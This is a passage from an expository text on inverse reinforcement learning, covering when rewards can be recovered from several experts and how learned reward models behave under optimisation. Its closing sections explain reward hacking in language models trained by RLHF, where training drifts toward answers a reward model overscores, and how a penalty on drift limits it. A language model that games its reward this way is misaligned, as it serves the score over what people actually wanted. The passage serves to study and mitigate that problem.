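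Cao and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 squares where a move sometimes sends the agent to a random neighbouring square. They recovered the reward from two agents who faced different amounts of randomness, and also from two who differed only in their discount factors. But the environments need to differ by a fair amount. When they are nearly the same, the equations are nearly redundant, and Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

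The method also depends on both agents having the same reward. An impatient colleague may well have different tastes too. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one agent whose surroundings change over time, which avoids this problem if the agent's preferences stay the same.

Choosing the second environment deliberately should reduce the number of demonstrations needed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) presents algorithms for choosing it, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need. They suit cases where the environment is easy to rearrange and expert demonstrations are hard to get.

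### When no number of experts is enough

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable the agent cannot influence, whose course depends only on its own past, the reward cannot be identified, even up to a constant, however many experts are observed. Weather is such a variable. The consultant may love sunny weeks or hate them, but no choice reveals which, because nothing the consultant does affects the weather. This is true whichever offices are open and however patient the consultant is.

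That ambiguity does not harm predictions of behaviour until the agent gains some control over the variable, such as through a job offer in a sunnier city. However, it immediately affects judgements about how well off the consultant is.

Rolland and colleagues therefore require less than full recovery of the reward. Two environments "generalise" to a third if every reward compatible with the behaviour in the first two leads to an optimal policy in the third. They prove that this happens exactly when observing an expert in the third environment would not narrow the set of compatible rewards further. This condition serves the same purpose as δ_inv = 0 does for a single decision. It is a rank condition that the analyst can check in advance.

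One of their tests uses a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The reward is not identifiable because the agent cannot affect the wind. But after observing four experts under different wind patterns, they could train an agent that behaved optimally under a new pattern.

Another test uses a standard model of a firm choosing how much to invest as its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states, identifying the reward would require a rank of 799, but two experts gave only 552. All the compatible rewards still predicted the right investment policy in a third environment, where the productivity shocks were at least 15 times as large as in the first two. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they recovered the three weights exactly. An analyst would need this extra assumption to value the firm's capital, but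 forecasting its investment did not require it.

### Systems trained on learned rewards

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. The reward is ambiguous in one harmless way, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes neither the comparisons between those answers nor the choice among them.

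The more serious problem is that training changes which answers occur. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study reward models that have a low average error on their data but produce a policy with large regret, meaning it earns much less true reward than the best policy would. They prove that a sufficiently low error on a given data distribution rules this out, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow it.

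A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose ordinary answers have a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. One answer in a thousand is odd, with a true reward of 0, but the model scores it at 10. The mean squared error on the data is only 0.1, yet a system trained to maximise the score will produce only odd answers. If the error were below 0.001, the model could not score odd answers above 1, so training would not favour them. But if odd answers made up one in a million of the data, the error would have to be below 0.000001 to guarantee this, and if they never occurred, no level of accuracy on the data could guarantee it.

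The factor c from the start of this section also applies here, but now the optimiser determines the new distribution and tends to produce one where c is large. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar bound for rewards transferred to a new environment. The regret is at most a constant times the error in the transferred values, and the constant grows with the square root of a coverage ratio. That ratio is large if the best policy in the new environment often visits situations that have little weight in the average error.

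Developers commonly respond by penalising the system for moving too far from the behaviour on which the reward model was trained. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (2026) explains that this helps because reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while the true reward falls, gets worse as the system drifts away from that data. The penalty keeps c small, but it also holds the system close to behaviour that people have already judged. The system therefore loses some of the ability to act well in new situations that made a learned reward attractive.
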